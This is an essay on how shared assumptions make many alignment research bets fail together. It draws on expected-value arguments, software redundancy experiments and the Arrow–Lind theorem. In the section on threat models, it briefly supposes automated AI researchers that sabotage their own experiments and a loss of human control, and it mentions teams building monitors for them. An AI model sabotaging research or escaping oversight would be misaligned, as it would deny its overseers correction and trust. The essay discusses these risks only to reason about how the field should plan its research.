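# Correlated failure when many alignment researchers take the same long-shot bet

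## Long-shot research bets and the usual case for risk neutrality

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people ask in the way people mean it, including future systems far more capable than humans. They don't yet have a method they broadly trust to work on such systems. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the head of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano says he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting humans control a superintelligence. So anyone who enters the field chooses among approaches that may well fail. Some are long-shot bets, meaning projects that will probably fail but would be very valuable if they succeeded.

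Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network as it works, is one example of this choice. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* sets the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had a similar goal, but during 2025 it turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, and it now measures its progress by empirical feedback (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). The pragmatic work may still turn out not to matter, but the researchers will find out sooner whether it is working. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* grants that less ambitious approaches can bring more immediate value, but defends the larger goal partly because mechanistic understanding would make it much easier to tell what is going on.

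### One researcher, two projects

Suppose a researcher has three years of funding and two projects in mind. The first is an incremental improvement to a tool that flags misbehaviour in AI systems already in use. She gives it a 90% chance of working, and success would do 10 units of good. The second is a general method for predicting from a network's internals when it will do something catastrophic. She gives that a 10% chance, but success would do 200 units of good. The figures come from *Be more ambitious*, a guide by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, where the units are lives saved.

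The expected value of an option is the sum, over all its possible outcomes, of the probability of each outcome times its value:

expected value = (probability of outcome 1 × value of outcome 1) + (probability of outcome 2 × value of outcome 2) + …

If failure is worth nothing, the incremental project has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9 units and the long shot has an expected value of 0.1 × 200 = 20. A risk-neutral researcher ranks options by expected value alone, with no penalty for variance (roughly, how widely the possible outcomes spread), so she takes the long shot even though it has a 90% chance of failing.

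Her answer depends on the accuracy of her guesses. The long shot is the better choice only if its true chance of success is above 4.5%, so if she has overrated her odds by a factor of three, she should have taken the incremental project. Errors that large are not unusual. *Be more ambitious* cites a survey in which more than 75% of players in the top division of American college basketball expected to turn professional, when about 2% do. Alignment researchers also disagree about which long shots are worth taking. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun names deep learning theory and agent foundations (the abstract study of what it is for a system to have goals and make decisions) among the ambitious directions with high expected value. One commenter replied that they did not want to see more people encouraged into either, and that much interpretability work probably hurt the field by drawing people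 away from better projects.

Risk aversion is the preference for a less risky payoff over a riskier one with the same expected value. A risk-averse person prefers a certain 20 units to a 10% chance of 200, while a risk-neutral person is indifferent. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Risk aversion* distinguishes pure risk aversion from the kind familiar from economics. Pure risk aversion is a dislike of gambles even when payoffs are measured in terms of what one actually cares about. The economic kind arises because each further dollar is worth less to a person than the last. Someone with no pure risk aversion can therefore still have good reason to be cautious with money. The same could hold for research successes, if the second success is worth less than the first.

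### Risk to the researcher and risk to the good

A researcher whose long shot fails may also lose years in which she could have built a publication record or earned a large salary. Braun guesses that Steven Byrnes, an independent researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, could earn more than ten times as much by joining an AI company and doing less ambitious safety work. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* warns that such research may require large personal sacrifices, tells readers to make sure they can back out, and says that nobody need feel too bad about declining to make those sacrifices.

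This is personal risk, and caution about it is reasonable. Altruistic risk is uncertainty about how much good the research will do for everyone else. The usual advice treats the two very differently, and 80,000 Hours' *Salary or startup?* (Shulman, 2012) explains why, using data on American companies backed by venture capital. The average founding team made $9.2 million from its shares, but about two thirds of teams made less than $1 million. For a founder who wants the money for personal spending, a standard allowance for risk aversion cuts the value of that gamble by more than 90%. A founder who means to give the money away doesn't need to make that cut, because a tenth vaccine protects a child about as well as the first did, while a tenth pair of shoes does its owner little good.

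*Be more ambitious* turns this into a rule that people should settle for good enough in their personal goals and maximise their impact. In practice, that means securing a fallback first (savings, skills, a job to return to) and then aiming high. The guide applies this rule only when failure would leave the world roughly where it was, and it mostly recommends avoiding projects that could do serious harm if they went wrong. In the example above, a failed alignment project does no good and no harm, and the researcher could cope with failure, so the only remaining risk is altruistic.

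### The argument for altruistic risk neutrality

Put in terms of alignment research, the usual argument has three premises.

1. What matters is how much good the whole field achieves, whoever achieves it.
2. Each researcher is a small part of the field, so within the range that one person can affect, twice the result is worth about twice as much.
3. Wins and losses average out across the many researchers who take long shots.

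Therefore each researcher should choose the project with the highest expected value, even if it will probably fail.

The first premise rules out a common motive. According to *Be more ambitious*, the people who come to 80,000 Hours for advice often want to feel confident that they have done some good. That wish concerns their own part in the outcome, but who succeeds makes no difference to those the research is meant to protect. Someone can accept this premise and still reject risk neutrality. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak argues that a person who wants only to do the most good may still have good reason to avoid risk, and so to divide donations among several organisations even when one looks most promising. This defence of pure risk aversion is contested, and *Risk aversion* notes that it looks irrational under a variety of assumptions. The dispute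 can stay open here because correlated research bets cause trouble even if Buchak is wrong.

Proponents of premise 2 acknowledge that it has a limit. Shulman treats a $1,000 donation as about as good as a one-in-ten chance of a $10,000 donation only so long as the donor's gifts do not become huge relative to the cause, because a very large donor uses up the best opportunities. Tomasik (2013), in Reducing Suffering's *When should altruists be financially risk-averse?*, argues that donors should be roughly risk neutral when giving to large charities that can absorb a lot of money. He argues that they should be risk averse when giving to a small start-up charity with few funders, since the first money determines whether the project can start at all and later money matters much less. A research field has a similar problem if a handful of people do most of the work on an approach.

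The third premise often receives little comment. In its simplest form, it concerns one person making many choices. *EA ideas 2* (2020) defends expected value by arguing that, over enough decisions, the average result tends towards it, so someone who always maximises expected value does the most good in the long run. A researcher makes too few decisions to take much comfort from this. Even ten independent long shots, each with a 10% chance of success, would leave her with about a one-in-three chance of never succeeding, and ten is a lot of projects for one career.

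So the averaging has to happen across people. *Be more ambitious* argues that if thousands of readers each took on a project with a 10% chance of success, "there would be hundreds of successes". On this view, an individual need not worry that she will probably fail, because someone else's long shot will succeed.

### What the averaging depends on

Suppose 1,000 researchers each work on a project with a 10% chance of success, and the projects succeed or fail independently. The expected number of successes is 100, and the actual number will almost always fall between 70 and 130.

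Now suppose that all 1,000 projects rest on a single claim about how advanced AI will work, and that this claim has a 10% chance of being true. Every project succeeds if the claim is true and fails if it is false. The expected number of successes is still 100, but there is a 90% chance of no successes and a 10% chance of 1,000.

A researcher in either of these two fields multiplies 10% by 200 units and gets 20, so she can't tell from her own calculation which field she is in. The averaging in premise 3 needs the outcomes to be largely independent, meaning that news of one project's failure should barely change the odds of the others. Projects have a shared assumption when the same claim about the world must be true for each of them to pay off. This leads to correlated failure, in which the projects fail together more often than they would if their outcomes were independent. The chance that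 every project in a real field fails depends on where the field lies between these two extremes.

Correlation would be harmless if the thousandth success did as much good as the first, because it doesn't change the expected number of successes. That is nearly true of vaccines. It is much less plausible for solutions to one problem, where a second working method is a useful backup but hardly doubles the value of the first. Tomasik gives an example with money. Two altruists can each join a start-up with a 3% chance of a $10 million payoff, and further money is worth much less once one of them has succeeded. If they join the same company, the chance of at least one payoff is 3%. If they join separate companies, it roughly doubles, especially if the companies are in different industries and so do not fail together. The altruists can choose separate companies and still be risk neutral about the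 good done, because the best choice for each depends on what the other does.

### Three places where projects can share an assumption

Alignment research has no exact counterpart to industries, but projects that look different can still depend on the same claim about what kind of AI people will build, how it will go wrong, or how a research result will make anyone safer.

A paradigm is the kind of AI system and research method that a project assumes, such as large language models trained by deep learning. The two visions of interpretability above disagree about how much understanding to aim for, and one is a longer shot than the other, but both study neural networks. If the first dangerously capable systems worked on some other principle, much of what both camps had learned could become useless at the same time, so choosing the safer project would not have protected a researcher from that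 risk.

A threat model is an account of how AI would cause a catastrophe. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, describes one in which AI systems take over AI research itself. Improvements in training and algorithms then directly raise the number and quality of automated researchers, who make further improvements, and the resulting acceleration could end in an irreversible loss of human control. Christiano thinks full automation could take anywhere from several months to several years. Suppose one team builds monitors for automated researchers and another tests whether those researchers sabotage their own experiments. Their technical work differs, and either may succeed while the other fails, but both are preparing for the same threat model. If the catastrophe happened another way, such as through people deliberately using AI as a weapon, both teams would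 have prepared for the wrong threat.

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which a research result is supposed to make the world safer. ARC's is unusually explicit. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a hoped-for pipeline that starts with watching a model during training to detect structure as it forms. That structure is used to improve a mathematical estimate of the model's behaviour, and from this to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. The model is then trained to lower that estimate, so nobody has to wait for a catastrophe to turn up in testing. Most of these steps are peculiar to ARC, so if one fails, other projects need not be affected. But the last step requires the developer of a powerful model to be willing and able to train against the estimate. Many projects that share no mathematics with ARC's also rely on a developer adopting a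 safety method, perhaps at some cost and under time pressure. If developers will not do that, those projects fail together, however good the research was.

A researcher can thus work on an unusual technical idea and still be making the same bet as many of her colleagues. How likely are such bets to fail all at once, and how much would a few independent ones help? Under what condition should each researcher still maximise expected value once she accounts for what everyone else is doing? The answers matter in practice only if the field portfolio, the distribution of all researchers and money across approaches, really is concentrated. If it is, why do so many able people converge? The questions about remedies are how researchers could divide themselves among approaches, what funders can do that individuals cannot, and who should give up a project that looks best on its own to work on one that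 fewer people have tried.

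## How shared assumptions make many bets fail together

The outcomes of most research projects fall between full independence and complete dependence on a single shared claim, because a project can fail even when the claim it rests on is true. For example, a team may be right that neural networks represent deception in a readable form but still fail to find that representation because the team chose the wrong tool or ran out of money.

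A simple common-cause model has two stages. The shared assumption holds with probability q. If it doesn't hold, every project fails. If it does, each of the N projects succeeds with probability r, and at this second stage the outcomes are independent. All N projects then fail with probability (1 − r)^N, so

chance of at least one success = q[1 − (1 − r)^N]

The part in square brackets is a probability, so it is at most 1, and the whole expression is at most q. Hiring more researchers moves the bracketed part closer to 1 but doesn't change q. If the assumption has a 10% chance of being true, researchers working under it can give the field at most a 10% chance of success, however many of them there are.

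### A hundred researchers with a 1% chance each

If 100 researchers each take an independent bet with a 1% chance of success, the probability that all of them fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The field therefore has about a 63% chance of at least one success.

Each project's 1% chance of success could instead come from needing an assumption that has a 10% chance of being true, with the project having a 10% chance of working if it is. The researchers can all share one such assumption or divide themselves among several independent ones.

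| Arrangement | Expected number of successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 independent bets | 1 | 63% |
| 10 assumptions, 10 researchers on each | 1 | 49% |
| 2 assumptions, 50 researchers on each | 1 | 19% |
| 1 assumption, 100 researchers on it | 1 | 10% |

In the second row, each group of ten has a 0.1 × (1 − 0.9^10) = 6.5% chance of producing at least one success, so all ten groups fail with probability 0.935^10, or about 51%.

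The rows differ only in how the successes cluster. With a single assumption, the field gets nothing 90% of the time and about ten successes at once the other 10% of the time. The first 22 researchers in that row bring the chance of at least one success to 9%, and the other 78 together add only one percentage point.

The same arithmetic applies to safeguards on a finished AI system. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together in one in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if they are perfectly correlated.

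The ceiling of q is strict only if no project can succeed without the assumption. Suppose each project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying off even when the assumption is false, perhaps because a tool for one kind of network also works on another. The figure in the bottom row then rises from 10% to almost 19%, about as much as a second independent assumption would add. So it matters a lot whether a false assumption makes the work worthless or just much less useful, and for most research nobody knows which.

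### How many independent bets a field is making

Correlation, usually written ρ, measures how far two outcomes move together. It is 0 for independent projects and 1 for projects that always succeed or fail together. In the common-cause model it is r(1 − q)/(1 − qr), which is about 0.09 for the 100 researchers on one assumption. Sharing that assumption cuts the field's chance of success from 63% to 10%, but comparing the projects two at a time would barely reveal the problem, because news that one had failed would lower another's odds only from 1% to 0.91%.

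The trouble comes from the number of pairs. If each project's result has variance σ², the variance of the total is

variance of the total = Nσ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The term Nσ² is the variance that N independent projects would have. Each project also has N − 1 partners, and each of those pairings adds ρσ². Since the number of pairings grows roughly with the square of N, a correlation too small to notice between two projects can dominate the total for a hundred. Dividing N by the bracket gives the effective number of independent bets:

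effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The effective number of projects is the number of independent projects whose average result would be as uncertain as that of the N correlated ones. With N = 100 and a correlation of ρ = 0.1, it is about 9. With N = 1,000, it is 9.9, and it stays below 1/ρ, here 10, however large the field becomes.

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that dependent sources of information are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) takes a formula for this number from survey sampling, where it corrects for the tendency of people in the same cluster to resemble each other, and applies it to groups of AI models that vote on an answer. Such groups are convenient to study because anyone can ask them the same question thousands of times. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits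 the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different models making rough numerical estimates, so thirty estimates from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones.

No one can run the alignment field thousands of times, so any ρ for it is a guess. The effective number also has a limitation that matters more here than in surveys, because it describes how much the total number of successes varies but doesn't determine the chance of getting none. In a second hypothetical field of 100 researchers, there is about one chance in 1,100 that some discovery makes every project succeed. Otherwise, the projects are independent and each has just over a 0.9% chance of success. This field matches the one with a single shared assumption in its 1% odds per project, correlation of 0.09 and effective number of 10, but its chance of at least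 one success is 60% rather than 10%. The chances differ because the correlation in the second field comes from the rare discovery, while the correlation in the first comes from a large chance that every project fails.

Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that sets of bets with the same individual odds and the same pairwise correlations can differ in how often every bet fails. In a test on 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 language models failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to their correlations predicted 2.1%. Only 17 problems make up that 5.2%, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Chen attributes the gap to a group of problems that every language model fails. A false shared assumption would similarly cause every bet that relies on it to fail. For a research field, asking which single claim could make every bet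 fail is therefore more informative than estimating an average correlation.

### Assumptions inside assumptions

So far each project has had one assumption, but real projects have several, and some are much more widely shared than others. For example, if a team wants to detect deception by reading a language model's internal activity, its success depends on claims at four layers, each of which presupposes the ones above it. The percentages are invented.

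- Problem: there is time for technical research to help, and developers will use what it produces (50%).
- Paradigm: the first dangerous systems are large neural networks of roughly today's kind (50%).
- Agenda, meaning the central idea behind a family of projects: such networks represent deception in a form that people can find (20%).
- Project: this team finds it (20%).

The product is 1%, so this is the same long shot as before. The whole field shares the first claim, everyone who studies neural networks shares the second, and only a handful of teams share the third. Suppose other agendas and paradigms have the same odds and are independent of these. A hundred researchers could then divide themselves among them in several ways.

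| Arrangement | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| One paradigm, one agenda | 5% |
| Two paradigms, one agenda in each | 9.5% |
| One paradigm, ten agendas | 21.5% |
| Two paradigms, five agendas in each | 26% |

The field's chance of success cannot exceed the product of the probabilities of the claims that everyone in it shares. If everyone works on one agenda, that product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 5%. The agenda is the least likely of the three claims, so spreading researchers across agendas helps most at first. With ten agendas, everyone shares only the first two claims, so the limit rises to 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, and the field's chance is already 21.5%. Doubling the headcount from 100 to 200 would raise that chance to only 22%, while moving half of the original 100 to a second paradigm would raise it to 26%. If exactly one of the two paradigms must be right, the same move would raise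 it to 31%.

None of these moves affects the claim in the top layer. If that claim is false, every row of the table is zero, and only work with a different theory of change would help.

Which layer carries the most risk therefore depends on the probabilities, and people disagree about them. Someone who is 95% sure that dangerous AI will be built from neural networks has little to gain from a second paradigm and should worry about agendas. But a field with dozens of competing agendas can look diverse even when most of its risk comes from a single claim that nobody questions.

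AI models show layers of this kind too. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) gave questions about images to 17 models from eight families. Models in a family share an architecture and training data. Their results correlated at 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families, a drop of only about a fifth. By one measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. Some of the correlation across families may have come from the questions, since a blurred photograph is hard for any model.

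### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Teams can fail together even when they don't copy each other, so keeping them apart may not prevent correlated failure. Software engineers had great hopes for separation in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the majority answer wins. If the versions fail independently, the chance of several failing on the same input is tiny.

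*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) directly tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, which then ran it on a million more and used a carefully checked 28th program to supply the right answers.

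Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, about 126 tests would have had multiple failures, about 100 standard deviations fewer.

Contact between the students does not seem to explain the shared failures, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson had found at that stage all involved programs from both universities. They traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four students, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers to a questionnaire about which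 parts of the task had been hardest.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and the two researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Some of the experiment's limits were plain from the start. The programmers were students, the longest program had about 1,000 lines, and everyone worked on the same problem.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used the same specification, so this does not answer the objection about relying on one problem. Five coding tools running 23 models wrote programs in three languages, and 48 programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Among the 146 pairs of programs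 in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. The main cause was that many programs computed the circle passing through three points, when the task called for the smallest circle enclosing them, which is sometimes smaller.

Redundancy still helped in both experiments. Ron and colleagues found that groups of three programs deciding by majority vote failed 131 times per million on average, against 387 for single programs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that, among the 1986 programs, the average group of three was about ten times as reliable as the average single program. Several correlated bets are usually better than one, though they are worth less than independent bets.

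### Difficulty as a common cause

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why isolation is not enough. Imagine everyone who might write the program. For each input, let its difficulty be the proportion of these people whose program would fail on it. Pick two programmers at random, with no contact between them. On any particular input their failures are independent, so both fail with a probability equal to the difficulty squared. But nobody knows which input will come next, and averaging over inputs gives

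chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is the probability that both fail if their failures are independent. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin has a 40% chance of tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another, and the conditions are equally likely. Each coin comes up tails half the time, so if they were independent, both would come up tails 25% of the time. They actually do so 26% of the time, although neither coin affects the other, because a tail on one makes the 60% condition more likely, and therefore a tail on the other.

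The effect grows with the number of versions. In one hypothetical case, a typical program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and the designers want a majority vote that fails less than once in a billion. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but seventeen are needed once the calculation allows for some inputs being harder than others.

For alignment research, the input is the way the world turns out to be: how advanced AI works, how it goes wrong, and what developers do. The difficulty of a world is the proportion of projects that would fail in it. The common-cause model is a special case with two kinds of world. In the first, which has a 90% chance, every project fails. In the second, 90% of projects fail. By the equation, the chance that two projects both fail is 98.1%, compared with 98.01% if failures were independent. The difference of 0.09 percentage points is the variance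 of difficulty. With 100 projects, the chance that all of them fail is 90%, compared with 37% if failures were independent.

The analogy to software understates the risk for researchers. A program runs on many inputs, so if it fails on an unlucky one, it can still succeed on the rest. Alignment researchers have only one world to work in, and if that world is hard for the methods they all use, they won't get another chance to do better.

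Researchers who never met, and who each judged the evidence honestly, would still fail together if they found the same things hard. Discouraging imitation may be worthwhile, but it can't remove this part of the correlation.

### Making the methods different on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that all the programmers come from the same population, with the same idea of what is hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If one team must use method A and another method B, each method has its own difficulty for each input, and the equation becomes

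chance that both fail = (average difficulty for A × average difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose two kinds of world are equally likely. Projects using method A have a 20% chance of success in the first and none in the second, and the reverse is true for method B. Each project has a 10% chance overall. The chance of at least one success is 18% for two projects using A, 19% for two independent projects, and 20% for one project using A and one using B. The mixed pair reaches 20% because in either world one of its projects has a 20% chance of success.

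Littlewood and colleagues report that the covariance between methods was positive in the 1986 data, and that the only negative covariance on record comes from a rather contrived experiment. They see no way at present to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. Mixing methods should still beat using one, even if their difficulties are positively correlated, as long as the methods are equally good on average and differ at all in which problems are hard for them. When one success is enough, it is also best to spread the teams evenly. With five teams and three equally good methods, a 2–2–1 split beats 3–1–1.

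Method B can be somewhat less likely to work than A and still be the better choice for the second team, but not if it hardly ever works. In the example above, if B's chance in its own world were 5% instead of 20%, one team on each method would have only a 12.5% chance of success, and putting both teams on A would be better. Splitting the teams is better only if B's chance is above 16%.

A second method also has to fail under different conditions from the first, and it is hard to know in advance whether it will. The AI-written programs differed in language, in model and in the company behind the model, yet many still got the same circle wrong. Software engineers can at least run tests, but Littlewood and colleagues note that even they seldom know the strengths and weaknesses of the methods available to them.

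## Whether each researcher should still be risk neutral

The usual case for risk neutrality assumes that each researcher is too small a part of her field to affect the value of a further result. But however small her part, that result may be worth a great deal if the field is otherwise failing and very little if it is already succeeding. If her project tends to succeed only when many others do, most of her results will come when they are worth least.

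### What one more project adds

Let W be the output of everyone else in the field, U(W) the value of that output to the world, and X the output of one additional project. Both W and X are uncertain. The project is worth the expected increase in value, E[U(W + X)] − E[U(W)], where E stands for expected value. If X is small compared with W, then

worth of the project ≈ E[U′(W)]E[X] + Cov(U′(W), X)

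U′(W) is the value of one more unit of output when the rest of the field has produced W. E[U′(W)] is the average of that value over the field's possible outcomes, and E[X] is the project's expected output. A researcher who multiplies odds by payoff is calculating the product of these two averages. The covariance corrects that product. It is positive if the project tends to produce more when further output is worth more than usual, and negative if it tends to produce more when further output is worth less. If the project is independent of the rest of the field, the covariance is zero and multiplying odds by payoff gives the right answer.

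Suppose the field is equally likely to do well or badly, and an extra unit of output is worth 1 if the field does well and 3 if it does badly, for an average of 2. A project with a 10% chance of producing one unit, however the field does, is worth 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. A second project has a 20% chance if the field does well and no chance otherwise. Its overall chance is also 10%, but it is worth only 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.1. A third project has a 20% chance if the field does badly and no chance otherwise, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.3. Even if that 20% fell to 14%, the third project would be worth 0.21, slightly more than the first.

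A researcher can prefer the project that works when the field does badly without being risk averse. She is maximising expected value, measured by the good done instead of the number of results. The variance of her own project doesn't appear in the formula because it belongs to a term that the approximation drops. That term depends on the square of the project's output, X, so if the output shrinks to a tenth, the dropped term shrinks to a hundredth, while the terms in the formula shrink only to a tenth.

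An alignment breakthrough might not be small compared with everything else the field produces. For a project that yields one success or nothing, there is an exact version:

worth of the project = chance of success × average value of one more success, given that this project succeeds

The average value of a project's success is taken over only the cases where the project works. Two projects with the same chance of success can therefore differ greatly in value if one of them works only when many others also work.

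### The Arrow–Lind theorem

The same condition appears in economists' work on how governments should treat risky investments. In 1970 Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind proved that, under certain conditions, the total cost of a public project's risk tends to zero as the government spreads the returns over more taxpayers. The government can then judge the project by its expected net benefit alone.

The proof depends on the fact that the amount a risk-averse person would pay to avoid a modest gamble grows roughly with the square of what is at stake. If 1,000 taxpayers share the gamble equally, each would pay about a millionth of what one person facing all of it would pay, and together they would pay about a thousandth. *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* (Gardner, 1979) quotes Arrow and Lind's explanation that the result comes from spreading a single risk in this way, not from the government's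 ability to pool many investments.

That makes the theorem a better reason for altruists to be risk neutral than the hope that wins and losses will average out across researchers, which depends on many other people taking long shots. Spreading the risk requires only that the project be small and independent of everything else, so a researcher could be risk neutral even if she were the only one in the field taking a long shot.

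Independence, however, is one of the theorem's conditions. The project's returns must have no statistical connection with what taxpayers would have earned without it. Magill (1984), in *On the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, worked out what remains when they do have a connection. Write y for a taxpayer's other income, z for the project's return and u′(y) for what a further dollar is worth to her. Once her share is tiny, each unit of it is worth less than its expected return by

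δ = −Cov(u′(y), z) / E[u′(y)]

This is the covariance term from the research formula with income in place of field output, the sign reversed, and the result divided by the average value of an additional dollar. It is zero if the project's payoff is independent of people's income, positive if the project tends to pay out when people are already well off, and negative if it tends to pay out when they are poor. Adding taxpayers makes each share smaller but leaves δ unchanged, so spreading the risk more widely doesn't remove this cost.

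Magill also considers a project and a population that both respond to the business cycle. Making the project more sensitive to the cycle lowers its value if it pays best in booms, but raises its value if it pays best in slumps, because it then provides better insurance. Research on an approach that would work only if the field's main assumption were false is like the project that pays best in slumps.

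Seven years after the theorem appeared, Foldes and Rees argued in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* that it applies only in extremely restricted circumstances. They thought independence unrealistic for many investments, such as infrastructure, whose returns follow national income closely. They also pointed out that a person's share of a public good doesn't shrink as the population grows. This problem is acute in alignment research. A method that prevents a catastrophe protects everybody completely, and everybody is exposed if it fails, so dividing the risk among eight billion people doesn't reduce it for any of them. A project can count as small only relative to the field's total output.

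It may not be small even by that standard. Magill gives an example in which the public project is the taxpayers' only income. They have no other income for it to be correlated with, yet they value it below its expected return however many of them share it. An alignment field in which nothing else has worked would be in much the same situation, because the first success would be its entire output.

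Foldes and Rees also object that the tax system can make a project's returns correlated with people's take-home incomes, even when they are independent of gross incomes, because both pass through the same budget. Alignment projects with unrelated technical prospects can likewise have correlated payoffs because they all need developers to adopt their results.

Arrow and Lind stated the independence condition themselves, but many readers overlooked it. Gollier (2024), in *The welfare cost of ignoring the beta*, reports that most governments still use a single discount rate (the annual rate at which they mark down future benefits) for all their projects, whether a project pays off in good times or bad. In Gollier's model, this reduces welfare by as much as permanently losing between 15% and 45% of consumption. *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem* says that a "fallacious interpretation"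 of the theorem helped public sectors expand.

Ahsan and Tsigaris (2002), in *Measuring the Social Discount Rate under Uncertainty*, found more reassuring evidence about how much the correlation matters in practice. Using American tax revenue from 1950 to 2000 as a stand-in for the returns on public investment, they estimated a risk premium well below that of the stock market, so ignoring it would be only a minor error. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because the premium could be small for public revenue as a whole and still vary enough between projects that treating them all alike wastes a lot of money. Alignment has no comparable record of returns from which to estimate either the overall premium or how much it varies between projects.

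### How fast the value of further successes falls

If every success is worth as much as the one before, U′(W) is constant, the covariance is zero, and correlation does not affect a project's value. A commenter made a similar point in response to *Uncorrelated Bets*, which argues that altruists should give up some expected value to avoid correlated bets, because returns compound. Its example is a stock that each year has a 95% chance of multiplying an investor's money by ten and a 5% chance of wiping it out. Someone who puts everything into that stock every year has enormous expected wealth, but less than a 1% chance of having any money after a century. The commenter objected that most charitable work does good directly and produces nothing to reinvest, so correlated bets are not bad in themselves. Another commenter replied that people and reputation do compound. This reply has some force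 for alignment, because if every prominent project failed at once, the field might struggle to recruit people for the next attempt.

If each additional success is worth less than the last, a project that tends to succeed along with the others is worth less than an independent project with the same odds. In the extreme case, where a single success solves the problem, a project matters only if it succeeds and all the others fail.

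A new researcher can join the field of 100 who share one assumption, or she can be the first to work under a separate, independent one. As before, the shared assumption has a 10% chance of being true, while the separate one has a 2% chance. Each researcher has a 10% chance of success if her assumption is true. The new researcher's own project is therefore five times as likely to work if she joins the crowd, with a 1% chance of success rather than 0.2%.

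If one success is enough, her contributions to the field's chance of success are:

- joining the crowd: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9^100 ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁷
- starting on the separate assumption: 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.0018

The factor 0.9^100 is the chance that all 100 others fail even though their assumption is true. The 0.9 in the other line is the chance that they all fail for any reason, which is almost exactly the chance that their assumption is false. The project less likely to succeed contributes nearly 6,800 times as much.

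The next table adds two other ways of valuing successes. In each row, the field's first success is worth 1.

| Value of further successes | Joins the crowd | Starts on the separate assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Each is worth as much as the first | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Each is worth half the one before | 0.00006 | 0.0018 |
| Only the first is worth anything | 0.00000027 | 0.0018 |

The middle row generously assumes that a second success is worth half as much as the first, but betting on the separate assumption is still worth 30 times as much as joining the crowd. If the crowd's assumption is true, the crowd will probably have about ten successes without her, and an eleventh would be worth about a thousandth of the first. Crowding can therefore make a project nearly worthless even well short of the extreme case.

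### When joining the crowd is better

Now suppose the work is much harder, so that a researcher working under either assumption has only a 0.1% chance of success if that assumption is true. One success is still enough.

- joining the crowd: 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.999^100 ≈ 0.00009
- starting on the separate assumption: 0.02 × 0.001 × 0.99 ≈ 0.00002

Joining the crowd is now more than four times as good as working on the separate assumption, although the crowd still has 100 researchers and the separate assumption still has none. Even if the crowd's assumption is true, the 100 researchers have less than a 10% chance of any success between them, so one more researcher is useful. A researcher can't judge whether an approach is saturated from headcount alone, because the answer also depends on each researcher's chance of success. The separate assumption becomes the better choice once 17 people are working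 in the crowd if that chance is 10%, but only at about 1,700 people if it is 0.1%.

She can reach the same ranking by comparing how likely each option is to succeed given that everyone else's work has failed. Her contribution is that probability multiplied by the chance that everyone else fails. Her choice has too little influence to change the chance that everyone else fails, so only the first probability differs between her options.

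In the easier case, each of the 100 researchers had a 10% chance of success if their shared assumption was true, so if they all fail, the probability of that assumption falls from 10% to about three in a million. In the harder case, they would probably all have failed even if the assumption was true, so its probability falls only to about 9%, which is still far above the separate assumption's 2%.

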